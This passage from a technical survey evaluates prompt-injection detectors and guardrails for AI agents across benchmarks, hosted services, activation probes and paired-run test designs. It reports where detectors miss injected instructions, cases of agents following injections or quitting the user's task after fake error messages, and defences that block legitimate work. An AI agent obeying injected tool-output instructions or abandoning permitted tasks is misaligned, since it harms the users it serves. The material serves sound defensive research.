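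Sheltron can also take the request, through an input field that its documentation does not describe for this purpose. Adding the request raised its area under the ROC curve on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, its default false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The developers may never have trained the detector to use the field this way, so these results are weak evidence about whether giving a detector the request helps.

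The user's request also did not help with every kind of attack. BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, and the hardest to detect ask the model to carry out an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and everything else caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61–69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's own question. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions and tasks. A broader question might catch more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms. Liu used only one prompt, so we don't know how large either effect would be.

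A model's score as a judge also does not predict how it behaves as an agent, so each role needs its own test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages containing injections, once by asking them to detect the attack and once, separately, by asking them to do a task with the page. In 74% of the cases where one of the fifteen models followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

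### Format and source labels

The format of a tool output can change a detector's false-positive rate severalfold. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate in the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection at the default threshold stayed at about 74%. Removing the markup from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

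Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. With the label "other", it flagged 28.6% of the clean tool outputs on AgentDojo and 85.6% on τ-bench. Labelling them as tool results reduced those rates to 10.6% and 4.4%. An operator who leaves such a label at a generic value could reject a good detector because of an integration mistake.

These changes are free, but they did not fix a detector that could not tell attacks from benign tool outputs. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo was lower with the more specific label than with the generic one, 20.1% against 30.3%. On τ-bench it was slightly higher, 95.2% against 92.3%.

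Detectors are also sensitive to the format of web pages. *BrowseSafe++* found that changing the page format changed how detectors ranked, and that converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format, lowered detection by 14–16 percentage points even though the whole injection remained in the text. Testers should therefore save outputs for the replay at the point where the guardrail inspects them, after the agent program has finished converting them. A tester who changes the format should set a new threshold and measure detection again.

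### Hosted services

Liu's study doesn't include commercial services, which many operators use. As of December 2026, no independent test of hosted detectors appears to report direct and indirect injection separately. Several 2026 tests come close, but each either combines the two or comes from a vendor.

The most careful independent test, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), covers only typed attacks. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its three authors works for a guardrail vendor. On two public sets of typed injections, Lakera Guard, a hosted detector from the security company Lakera, caught 95.6% with 14.4% false positives, while PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives. PIGuard is still not an easy choice, because it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Waibl and colleagues say that their benchmark does not cover agents, so it does not show whether Lakera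 Guard's detection rate drops similarly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector against services from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera on 1,018 texts in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. They combined direct injection, indirect injection and requests for harmful content in one detection rate, and counted a text as caught if any filter flagged it, including filters for hate or violence. Their product caught the most attacks, 822 of 852, which was ten more than Lakera's. The benign texts were borderline cases from collections of attacks, so the false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

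For the consultancy ML6, Sendín (2026) tested four services on about 80,000 Dutch prompts in *Inside AI Guardrails*. Cisco's service had the best F1 score, with a detection rate of 84.3% and a false positive rate of 8.9%. Google's Model Armor had rates of 84.6% and 15.5%. ML6 sells none of the four, though Sendín's biography mentions collaborations with Cisco. Sendín gives no separate figures for indirect attacks.

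The benchmark AgentShield also pools direct and indirect attacks, in a category of 205 cases. Lakera Guard caught 97.6% of these but blocked 41.5% of the legitimate requests in another category. Those requests are questions about subjects such as security, medicine and history, so an operator can learn little from them about false alarms on tool outputs. AgentShield's score penalises products for blocking them. Deepset, which Liu had dropped as unusable, came second of the seven products overall.

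Only NeuralTrust, which sells a competing detector, published separate figures for indirect attacks. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 96% of attempts to override instructions but 51% of the attacks that NeuralTrust classed as indirect. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 70% and 0%, and NeuralTrust's own detector caught 99% and 90%. These figures are limited evidence because NeuralTrust wrote the test to its own categories, which it acknowledges gives its detector an advantage, and because the "indirect" cases are one of eight families in a test of jailbreak prompts. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields*, Microsoft's service has separate inputs for user prompts and documents. If NeuralTrust submitted the indirect cases as user prompts, the check designed for them never ran, and the 0% does not measure how well that check works.

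NeuralTrust also has a dedicated detector for indirect injection and reports 99.8% detection with 0.6% false positives. The test texts come from the same collection as the training data, as they do for PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA. Of the seven sources, detection was lowest on injections in web pages for browser agents, at 81%.

The tests disagree widely about the same products. Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate.

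| Test | Texts | Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mixed attacks and harmful requests | 87.2%, 10.2% | 83.9%, 14.5% | 95.3%, 12.7% |
| Sendín | Dutch prompts | 32.7%, 6.9% | 63.8%, 10.9% | – |
| NeuralTrust | Jailbreaks in nine languages | 74.1%, 0.0% | 33.0%, 0.0% | – |
| Waibl and colleagues | Typed injections | – | – | 95.6%, 14.4% |

Bedrock's detection rate ranges from 33% to 87% across the tests, and Microsoft's service does better than Bedrock in one test and worse in two. The tests differ in language, settings and the definition of an attack, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results. None of these rates reliably predicts how a service would perform on a particular agent's tool outputs. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a product directory, listed lab tests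 of both the Amazon and Microsoft services as pending.

Until then, operators can run the replay themselves, since testing a hosted service requires only the saved texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts a document without a user prompt, or a prompt without a document, so a tester can measure each channel separately. Setting a threshold for 1% false positives may be impossible, because Prompt Shields returns only a yes or no and Bedrock returns one of four confidence levels. The tester can instead measure the service's false-positive rate on the clean outputs, adjust the threshold of an open detector such as Horizon Labs or Prompt Guard 2 to match it, and compare how many attacks each catches.

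## Why detectors miss instructions inside retrieved and tool-returned text

In Liu's replay, PIGuard received every AgentDojo attack and, at a 1% false-positive rate, missed nearly all of them. Connecting it to more channels would not have helped, because it had already processed the text. Such misses have three main explanations. The detector may have learned to recognise its training datasets instead of attacks, it may not be given the user's request, or its input format may have no place for a tool call.

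### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Developers often test a detector on text from the datasets they trained it on. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates the results. The study combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, indirect injections from BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject, and ordinary emails and requests. The detector is a logistic-regression probe on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

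Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, splitting the pooled prompts into five parts and testing the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset appeared in both training and testing, and the probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and treating two similar password sets as one dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912.

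With that drop, the share of cases in which a benign prompt outscored an attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. With activations from three other models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

Some of the drop may come from pooling scores across datasets. A differently trained probe scores each held-out dataset, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. These shifts can lower the pooled AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts within its dataset well. Operators would have the same problem, since they too must fix one threshold in advance. Pooling also doesn't explain the poor ranking within BIPIA, where the AUC was 0.655.

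A probe could do well in cross-validation without learning much about attacks, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. If a probe learns what an Enron email looks like, it can label all 10,000 of them correctly without having to recognise an injection. The datasets are also easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

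Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset.

Results on the indirect injections varied widely by dataset and model. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified 63% of BIPIA's texts correctly and detected 71% of the LLMail-Inject emails and 99% of the InjecAgent attacks. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. When Fomin held out all three indirect datasets at once, accuracy on them fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on two of the indirect datasets therefore barely improved accuracy on the third.

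### Do shortcuts cause the misses?

Fomin also looked for the features behind the drop. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, makes this easier because each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. A second probe, trained on these features, gives feature *j* a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrained it without each dataset *i* in turn and calculated how much of the weight survived in the worst case:

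retention of feature j = minimum over i of (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

A feature that signals attacks in general should have a retention near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, which suggests that their value depended on one dataset. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give from 14% to 56%.

In the same study, removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points out of 100, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

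Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if these directions had only been a distraction. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results for individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points on LLMail-Inject to a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

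Other studies find similar drops with other kinds of detector. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a text classifier on a random split and 75.5% on a test consisting mostly of attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70% of the test texts shared their first 50 characters with a training text, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier can handle unfamiliar text. Akinrele and Gowda found that a simple model based on word patterns stayed competitive with much larger networks on a set of difficult injections, and that no detector led on every test set. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a case study in which the length, position or visual appearance of the text could explain an injection probe's high AUC.

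Some detectors transfer well to new documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for one narrow attack type, trigger-based injection. Its benign training texts came from a single collection of emails, but its AUC was at least 0.9996 on short excerpts from other sources, including Wikipedia and web pages. A detector with a narrow enough target can therefore work on new kinds of documents. Fomin's held-out datasets usually differed from the training data in both documents and attacks, so the study cannot show which difference reduced detection more. Liu found that the form of the training inputs mattered more than familiar attack text, which suggests that the documents matter a good deal for broader detectors.

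Testers who train or fine-tune a detector should hold out whole data sources for evaluation. Biswas describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that does this, removes duplicates across datasets, and fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate. This is closer to what an operator faces than AUC alone, but it still measures only the effect of a change in data. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate further.

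### What the rates by attack type show

Fomin also ran three existing guardrails on the same prompts. The table shows the share of each attack type that each guardrail caught, alongside the probe's results on held-out datasets. "Agentic" means InjecAgent's attacks in tool responses, and "mixed" means datasets that combine several attack types.

| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | LLM judge | Fomin's probe |
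|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Agentic | – | – | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Mixed | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Detection rates on indirect attacks are low, at 7–37% according to the summary of the study's first version, which concluded from these figures that all three guardrails fail on such attacks. But the channel is only one of several differences between the rows. Llama Guard's developers trained it to recognise harmful requests, which are dangerous whoever makes them. Many of BIPIA's inserted instructions are harmless in themselves, and some fall outside Meta's definition of an attack for Prompt Guard 2. Fomin also labels every LLMail-Inject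 email as an attack, including the many that failed.

The 100% for password extraction also needs careful interpretation. All of those prompts begin with the same system message about a secret password, and Fomin gave Prompt Guard 2 the whole conversation as text, so the detector may have been reacting partly to that message.

In another benchmark, from *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Prompt Guard 2 instead did worse on direct injections. It missed 70–100% of indirect injections, depending on the application area, and 95–100% of direct ones. The direct attacks are mostly ordinary-sounding requests that contradict a rule set by the operator. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model focuses on explicit, known attack patterns, so it is unsurprising that it misses these requests. For this detector, how openly an attack tries to override earlier instructions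 seems to matter more than where the attack appears.

The guardrails' false-positive rates also differ too much to compare the columns directly. Fomin says in the summary that the probe leads at matched false-positive rates, but the detailed results only partly support this. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections, more than twice Llama Guard's share. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5%, while Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, caught 37.3%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would therefore do better with Prompt Guard 2, at least on these data.

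### Instructions that are wrong only for the task

A detector can also miss an injection because nothing in the text itself is suspicious. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". That instruction is useful to the writing assistant, but the same sentence in a calendar event's description should not change how an agent answers a question about a meeting. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out that most detectors still decide from the untrusted text alone.

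At any threshold, such a detector must either block the writing assistant's advice or let the calendar injection through. Researchers have tried several ways of giving detectors the user's request.

**TaskTracker.** Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compare a model's activations before and after it processes outside text. They first run the model on the user's request alone and save the activations h at the last token. They then run it on the request together with the retrieved text and take the difference:

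change = h(request + retrieved text) − h(request)

A logistic regression classifies this change as clean or injected. The idea is that an injected instruction shifts the model's representation of its task much more than an ordinary document does.

On a test set with new attack types, TaskTracker had an AUC of 0.996, against 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for the first Prompt Guard. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, code and synthetic emails, its AUC fell to 0.934. Prompt Shields, which Microsoft had trained on similar data, reached 0.959, and TaskTracker reached 0.989 after it was retrained on such data. This looks like the dataset effect again, since access to the user's request did not remove the need for familiar training data. The study does not report detection rates at a low false-positive rate, so it is hard to judge how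 useful any of these detectors would be in an agent.

TaskTracker uses the request as a baseline, but it does not check whether a new instruction serves that request. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this correct because they think a model should never carry out instructions found in data. It could cause false alarms for the writing assistant. In one experiment, they asked a model to summarise ordinary chat conversations, which naturally contain instructions, and converted the change in activations into a distance. The distance averaged 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation. An operator who rewrites the system prompt may therefore need to recalibrate the detector.

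The method takes fairly little compute because it needs only two passes through the model, one of them short, and generates no text. Like other probes, it works only where the operator can access the model's activations.

AlignSentinel, a classifier by Jia and colleagues, is designed to separate helpful instructions from harmful ones directly. It labels text as a misaligned instruction, meant to override the user's task; an aligned instruction, which supports the task; or no instruction. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. For every pair of one token from the tool output and one from the user's request, it collects a list of attention weights, one from each head in each layer. The simpler version averages these lists over all the pairs and classifies the result. A more accurate version passes each list through a small network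 before averaging.

To test AlignSentinel, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write requests and tool responses for 80 agents in eight application areas, and set aside two agents from each area for testing. In the main comparison, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of indirect injections and raised false alarms on at most 1% of benign responses. A summary across three models reports higher average miss rates, from 2% to 5%. A version of TaskTracker trained on the same data missed 10–39% of injections and raised false alarms on 1–37% of benign responses.

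AlignSentinel also transferred fairly well. Trained only on its developers' benchmark, it missed at most 3% of the tool-use attacks in a second benchmark and 5% of the attacks in a third. On the third, however, its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 15%, depending on the model and the version of the classifier. At the high end, it would block many of an agent's harmless tasks.

The amount of attention data grows with the length of both texts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each pair of tokens yields 1,024 numbers. A 1,000-token email and a 50-token request would yield about 51 million numbers. As with TaskTracker, the operator has to run an open model.

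Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik's method works from text alone, using a separate encoder instead of the agent's model. The encoder converts each sentence into a vector. It also encodes the request and the full document together, first with the sentence and then without it. Subtracting the second result from the first shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. A classifier uses the sentence's vector and this difference to decide whether to remove the sentence, so the agent can still use the rest of the document.

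They report that the method beats earlier defences on task completion, attack success, or both. They generated its training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four application areas, so results on that benchmark are weaker evidence than those on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and tasks. A direct implementation would need 41 encodings for a 20-sentence email, and most would cover nearly the whole email.

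An LLM judge can be given the user's request without special training, but the question it is asked also matters. Fomin and Liu both tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. Fomin asked it to classify whole prompts as safe or unsafe, and it caught 21.5% of InjecAgent's attacks. Liu gave it the user's request and asked about unrequested actions, and it caught 78.3% of the InjecAgent attacks placed in τ-bench's records. The records and thresholds differed, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

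On BIPIA, Liu's version of the judge did poorly even with the request. In a smaller test, Fomin found that mentioning indirect injection in the judge's prompt raised detection from 11.0% to 23.5% and lowered false positives from 1.4% to 0.5%. The prompt with the highest detection rate also flagged 91% of BIPIA's benign emails.

### How often the task is really needed

The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the AlignSentinel experiments themselves. Jia and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on their data, using Chen and colleagues' method, and gave it only the tool response, not the user's request. It missed 0–17% of the indirect injections and raised false alarms on at most 3% of benign responses. Horizon Labs' detector, which led both of Liu's agent benchmarks, does not receive the request either.

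These results probably reflect the benchmarks as much as the detectors. If a classifier can separate aligned from misaligned instructions without seeing the task, it must be relying on their wording or subject. The direct attacks in the same benchmark are a better test because Jia and colleagues made many of them by reversing a rule in the system prompt, so their labels depend on that rule. In that test, the text-only classifier missed up to 72% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 25% of benign prompts, while AlignSentinel's error rates were at most 1%.

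Knowing the user's task seems to matter most when helpful and harmful instructions look alike, and most public tests of indirect injection contain few such cases. Jia and colleagues note that AgentDojo and InjecAgent include hardly any helpful instructions in their tool outputs. AgentDyn does include them, and Gupta and Tembey cite it as evidence that defences with good results on fixed benchmarks can block useful guidance.

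A tester can estimate how much it matters, for a particular agent, that the detector doesn't see the user's request. One person labels a sample of missed attacks and harmless instructions using only the tool output, and another labels the same sample with the user's request as well. If the first person does about as well as the second, the tool output contains enough information, and better training data may fix the misses. If the first person is mostly guessing, a text-only detector will have the same difficulty.

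Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, examined whether detectors that use a model's internal signals catch the attacks that actually work. They adapted five such methods to two recent open models, tested each on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and then separated the attacks that the model followed from those it ignored.

| Method and model | AUC, successful attacks | AUC, failed attacks |
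|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted request, while PIShield is a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present. On Qwen, the two methods have almost the same overall AUC, 0.794 and 0.793, but PIShield is much worse at ranking the attacks that succeed. The overall AUC does not show this difference, so a tester should calculate detection separately for attacks that the unguarded agent follows. The versions tested are adaptations, so the results do not settle which original method is better.

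### Tool calls that a detector cannot represent

Fomin's table has blank cells for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard because Fomin considers them inapplicable to agentic attacks. Fomin says they cannot represent tool schemas, the structured definitions of the tools an agent can use. But Liu ran Prompt Guard 2 on tool outputs without difficulty, as did Jia and colleagues.

The disagreement is about what counts as the input. Fomin's version of an InjecAgent case is a complete conversation, with the tool definitions, the user's request, the tool call, and the response that contains the injection. Llama-3.1-8B has a native format for all of this, which the probe can use. Prompt Guard 2 does not, and Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes its input as a string with no required structure. A tester can therefore give it the tool response as plain text, as the other two studies did. The classifier then receives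 the injected words but not the tool definitions or any reliable indication of who wrote the text.

The blanks thus mean that Fomin did not run the test, not that detection was 0%. Fomin converted conversations to plain text for two other classifiers, ProtectAI's and Deepset's, and put the tool information into a readable form for the judge. Fomin could have done the same for Prompt Guard 2.

Llama Guard is more restricted, because the version Fomin used accepts only alternating user and assistant messages. A tool response would have to be relabelled as one of these, which would be easy but probably wouldn't help much, since Llama Guard screens for harmful content and many injections contain none.

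Input format does not explain most of the misses in these studies. Prompt Guard 2 received tool responses as plain text in both Liu's tests and those of Jia and colleagues, but its detection rates differed. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 58–69% of the attacks in Liu's two agent benchmarks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught at most 30% in any of Jia and colleagues' application areas. Liu's threshold, which allowed 1% false positives, may have flagged text more readily, but the attacks also differed. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, and Meta built the detector to recognise that kind of text.

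A suitable format doesn't guarantee detection either. Fomin's probes received InjecAgent's tool calls in each model's own format. When that dataset was held out of training, detection ranged from 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B to 100% on Gemma-3-27B. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 29% at one layer and 65% at another. An operator should run a text classifier on the saved tool outputs as plain text before rejecting it because it lacks a field for tool calls.

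## Recording which attacks were caught and what stopped them

Testing a detector on saved tool outputs shows which attacks it flags, but not whether flagging them prevents harm. Testers have to run the agent to find that out, and they usually measure the attack success rate. This is the share of attacks that succeed, so it doesn't show why the others failed.

In *RAISED*, screening tool outputs with Prompt Guard 2 made almost no difference to how often two agents carried out InjecAgent's plainly worded attacks. The rate was 0.9% with the detector and 1.0% without it for an agent running on Google's Gemma-4-12B, and 24.7% with it and 26.7% without it for one running on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. The gap between 0.9% and 24.7% comes from the models, so the 0.9% rate by itself would make the detector look more effective than it was.

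### Other reasons why an attack fails

Recent models resist many injections without any added defence. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark, and the models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks by themselves. They resisted 100% with the researchers' own system, ClawGuard, so it added at most 7.22 percentage points. The results are more informative on a benchmark of attacks in tool descriptions, where the models were weaker. They resisted 62.1% of those attacks on average by themselves and 89.5% with ClawGuard.

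A permission check can also stop an attack, and ClawGuard is mainly a tool of this kind. Before the first tool call, it drafts rules about which tools, files and network addresses the user's task requires, and the user confirms them. It then compares each proposed call with the rules, so it can refuse a call even when the model is already following an injected instruction. In an agent that has both a permission check and a detector, a refused call counts as a failed attack even if the detector missed the injection.

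The agent may also never read the attack, because it chose a different tool or stopped early. In *INFUSE*, whose agents work on long tasks through a command line, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%. But a spending limit had cut its runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

An agent that stops work is not necessarily safe either, so "refused" is too vague an entry for a test record. *INFUSE* sorts refusals by cause. Some agents recognised the injection, while others lacked a permission or ran into a real software error. Others believed a fake business rule or error message in the injected text and gave up on the user's task, which may be what the attacker wanted. An LLM judge labelled 100 of 37,836 runs as refusals, and in 98 of those the agent left the user's task unfinished.

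### Running each attack with and without blocking

A tester can isolate the detector's contribution by running every attack twice with the same model, task and settings. In the first run, the detector scores each text but the system blocks nothing. In the second, the system acts on the flags. The first run shows both whether the detector flagged each attack and how the agent behaved when nothing was blocked, so the tester can cross-tabulate the two. The counts below are invented and are for an agent that reads all 200 attacks and has no other protection.

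| Run without blocking | Agent complied | Agent did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector flagged the attack** | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| **Detector passed the attack** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The detector flags 120 of the 200 attacks, a detection rate of 60%. But the agent ignored 114 of those 120 anyway. Once the system starts blocking, the 6 attacks in the top left cell fail, and the 24 below them still succeed. The attack success rate falls from 15% to 12%. As a share of the attacks that would have worked,

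share of successful attacks prevented = (30 − 24) / 30 = 20%

A vendor could truthfully report that this detector flags 60% of attacks and that 88% of attacks on the guarded agent fail. Neither figure shows that the detector prevented only one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

If the flags were unrelated to whether the agent complies, the detector would have flagged about 18 of the 30 successful attacks (60%). It flagged only 6 because, in this example, it is best at recognising attacks the model already resists. Real detectors can have the same weakness, as PIShield did in Gupta and Tembey's tests.

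Thirty successful attacks are a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 30 is 10% to 37%. Pairing the runs still helps, because the tester can look only at the attacks whose outcome changed. If the guarded and unguarded agents had each faced a different set of 200 attacks, the difference between 12% and 15% could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test, which *INFUSE* uses for some of its comparisons, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if changes in both directions were equally likely. In the example, six attacks succeeded only without blocking and none succeeded only with it, so the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If 11 outcomes had changed in the detector's favour and 5 against it, the net gain would still be six attacks, but the probability would be about 21%.

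Outcomes can be worse with the detector blocking than without it, either because a model's output varies from run to run or because an agent that loses one tool output searches elsewhere and finds another injection. Running the version without blocking twice shows how many outcomes change by chance.

To save money, a tester might rerun only the attacks that succeeded once, this time with the detector. This exaggerates the detector's effect, because attacks selected for succeeding once tend to succeed less often on any second run. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had succeeded in its own agent program and repeated them in Claude Code and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again, even though no detector was used, but much of the drop probably comes from the change of agent program. To separate out the detector's effect,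 the tester also needs to rerun the selected attacks without blocking.

Paired runs can also mislead when two protections overlap. Suppose a detector and a permission check would each stop the same attack. Switching off either one doesn't change the outcome, because the other still stops the attack. A tester comparing these runs would credit neither protection, while the system's log would show only a block by the detector, which acts first. Running the attack with both protections, with each one alone and with neither shows that either is sufficient. This takes four runs per attack, so a tester might do it only for a random sample.

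### Detectors inside running agents

*RAISED* gives enough figures to estimate what Prompt Guard 2 prevented on three models. The paper mainly tests a training method and includes the detector as one of several alternatives. The table compares agents with no defence to agents with the detector. Its fourth column divides the fall in the attack success rate by the original rate, as in the example above.

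| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, detector | Relative reduction | User's task completed under attack, no defence | User's task completed under attack, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemma | 39.5% | 16.1% | 59% | 64.0% | 42.9% |
| AgentDojo, Nemotron | 11.7% | 5.7% | 51% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 5.8% | 2.7% | 53% | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| AgentDyn, Gemma | 53.4% | 37.9% | 29% | 55.5% | 34.1% |
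| AgentDyn, Nemotron | 17.6% | 12.8% | 27% | 19.6% | 15.7% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen | 4.2% | 3.3% | 21% | 64.8% | 47.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 prevented 51–59% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo, and 21–29% on AgentDyn. This relative reduction is a better measure of the detector than the attack success rate with the detector in place. On AgentDojo, that rate ranges from 2.7% on Qwen to 16.1% on Gemma, a sixfold difference, although the detector prevented a similar share of successful attacks on both models.

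With no attack present, the detector changed task completion by at most 1.7 percentage points, which fits the very low false-positive rates that Liu measured for it. Under attack, it reduced task completion much more, because the system deletes the whole of a flagged output, including the information the user needed. On AgentDojo with Qwen, the detector prevented about 3 successful attacks per 100 attacked runs, but it made the agent fail the user's task in about 21 more runs. In most of those runs, Qwen would probably have ignored the injection and finished the task. With Gemma, which is easier to attack, the detector prevented 23 successful attacks, and the agent failed 21 more tasks.

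A correct detection can therefore leave the user worse off. Losing seven tasks to prevent one successful attack may still be worthwhile if the attack would have emptied a bank account. The total loss would also be small, since most real tasks contain no attack. For an agent that only summarises web pages, removing the suspicious sentences instead of the whole output would make more sense.

The wording of the attack mattered even more than the model. Prompt Guard 2 barely lowered Nemotron's attack success rate on InjecAgent's plain attacks, but cut it from 33.7% to 0.2% on the version with the forceful opening. Averaging the two results would make the detector look moderately effective against both.

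*INFUSE* tested two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with five agent models. The system asked the classifier whether text from the agent's environment contained an attempt to override instructions, and replaced any text the classifier labelled malicious. The test used 20 attacks on up to 10 tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. With no defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 19.6% over the full benchmark. Llama Guard reduced the rate to 44.0% and Qwen3Guard to 43.8%, so each stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Repeatedly instructing the agent to follow only the user's original request reduced the rate to 14.3%.

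The comparison is rough because some models did not run every task under every defence. It is also a limited test of the two classifiers, since their developers trained them to judge harmful content, not to answer this question. *INFUSE* restricts its conclusion to the configuration it tested and gives no task-completion figures for the two classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether they removed only attacks or also broke the agents' ordinary work.

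Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that this second possibility occurs with the detector that comes with AgentDojo. They ran the detector with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, to which they added data-stealing attacks.

| GPT-4o agent | Attack success | Task completed, no attack | Task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
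| AgentDojo, detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| τ-bench, no defence | 56.1% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| τ-bench, detector | 0.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

With the detector in place, no attacks succeed on τ-bench, but the agent completes only 7% of its ordinary tasks. An agent that completes so few tasks gives attackers few opportunities, so the 0% attack success rate does not show how well the detector distinguishes attacks from harmless records. The paper cites ProtectAI for detectors of this type, and ProtectAI v2 flagged most clean τ-bench outputs in Liu's replay, which would explain the low task completion rate.

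Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose rewriting tool outputs instead of flagging them. A language model receives the user's request and the tool output, then returns the output without any suspected injection. No attacks succeeded against this sanitizer on either benchmark, and the agent completed 69.2% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, more than with no defence. Completion of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. When the researchers let an attacker adapt to the defence, 30% of attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks succeeded. Because a rewriting defence may never produce a flag, the tester has to record the text before and after rewriting and compare the two to see whether the injection is gone and the useful data is still there.

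### When the benchmark decides the outcome

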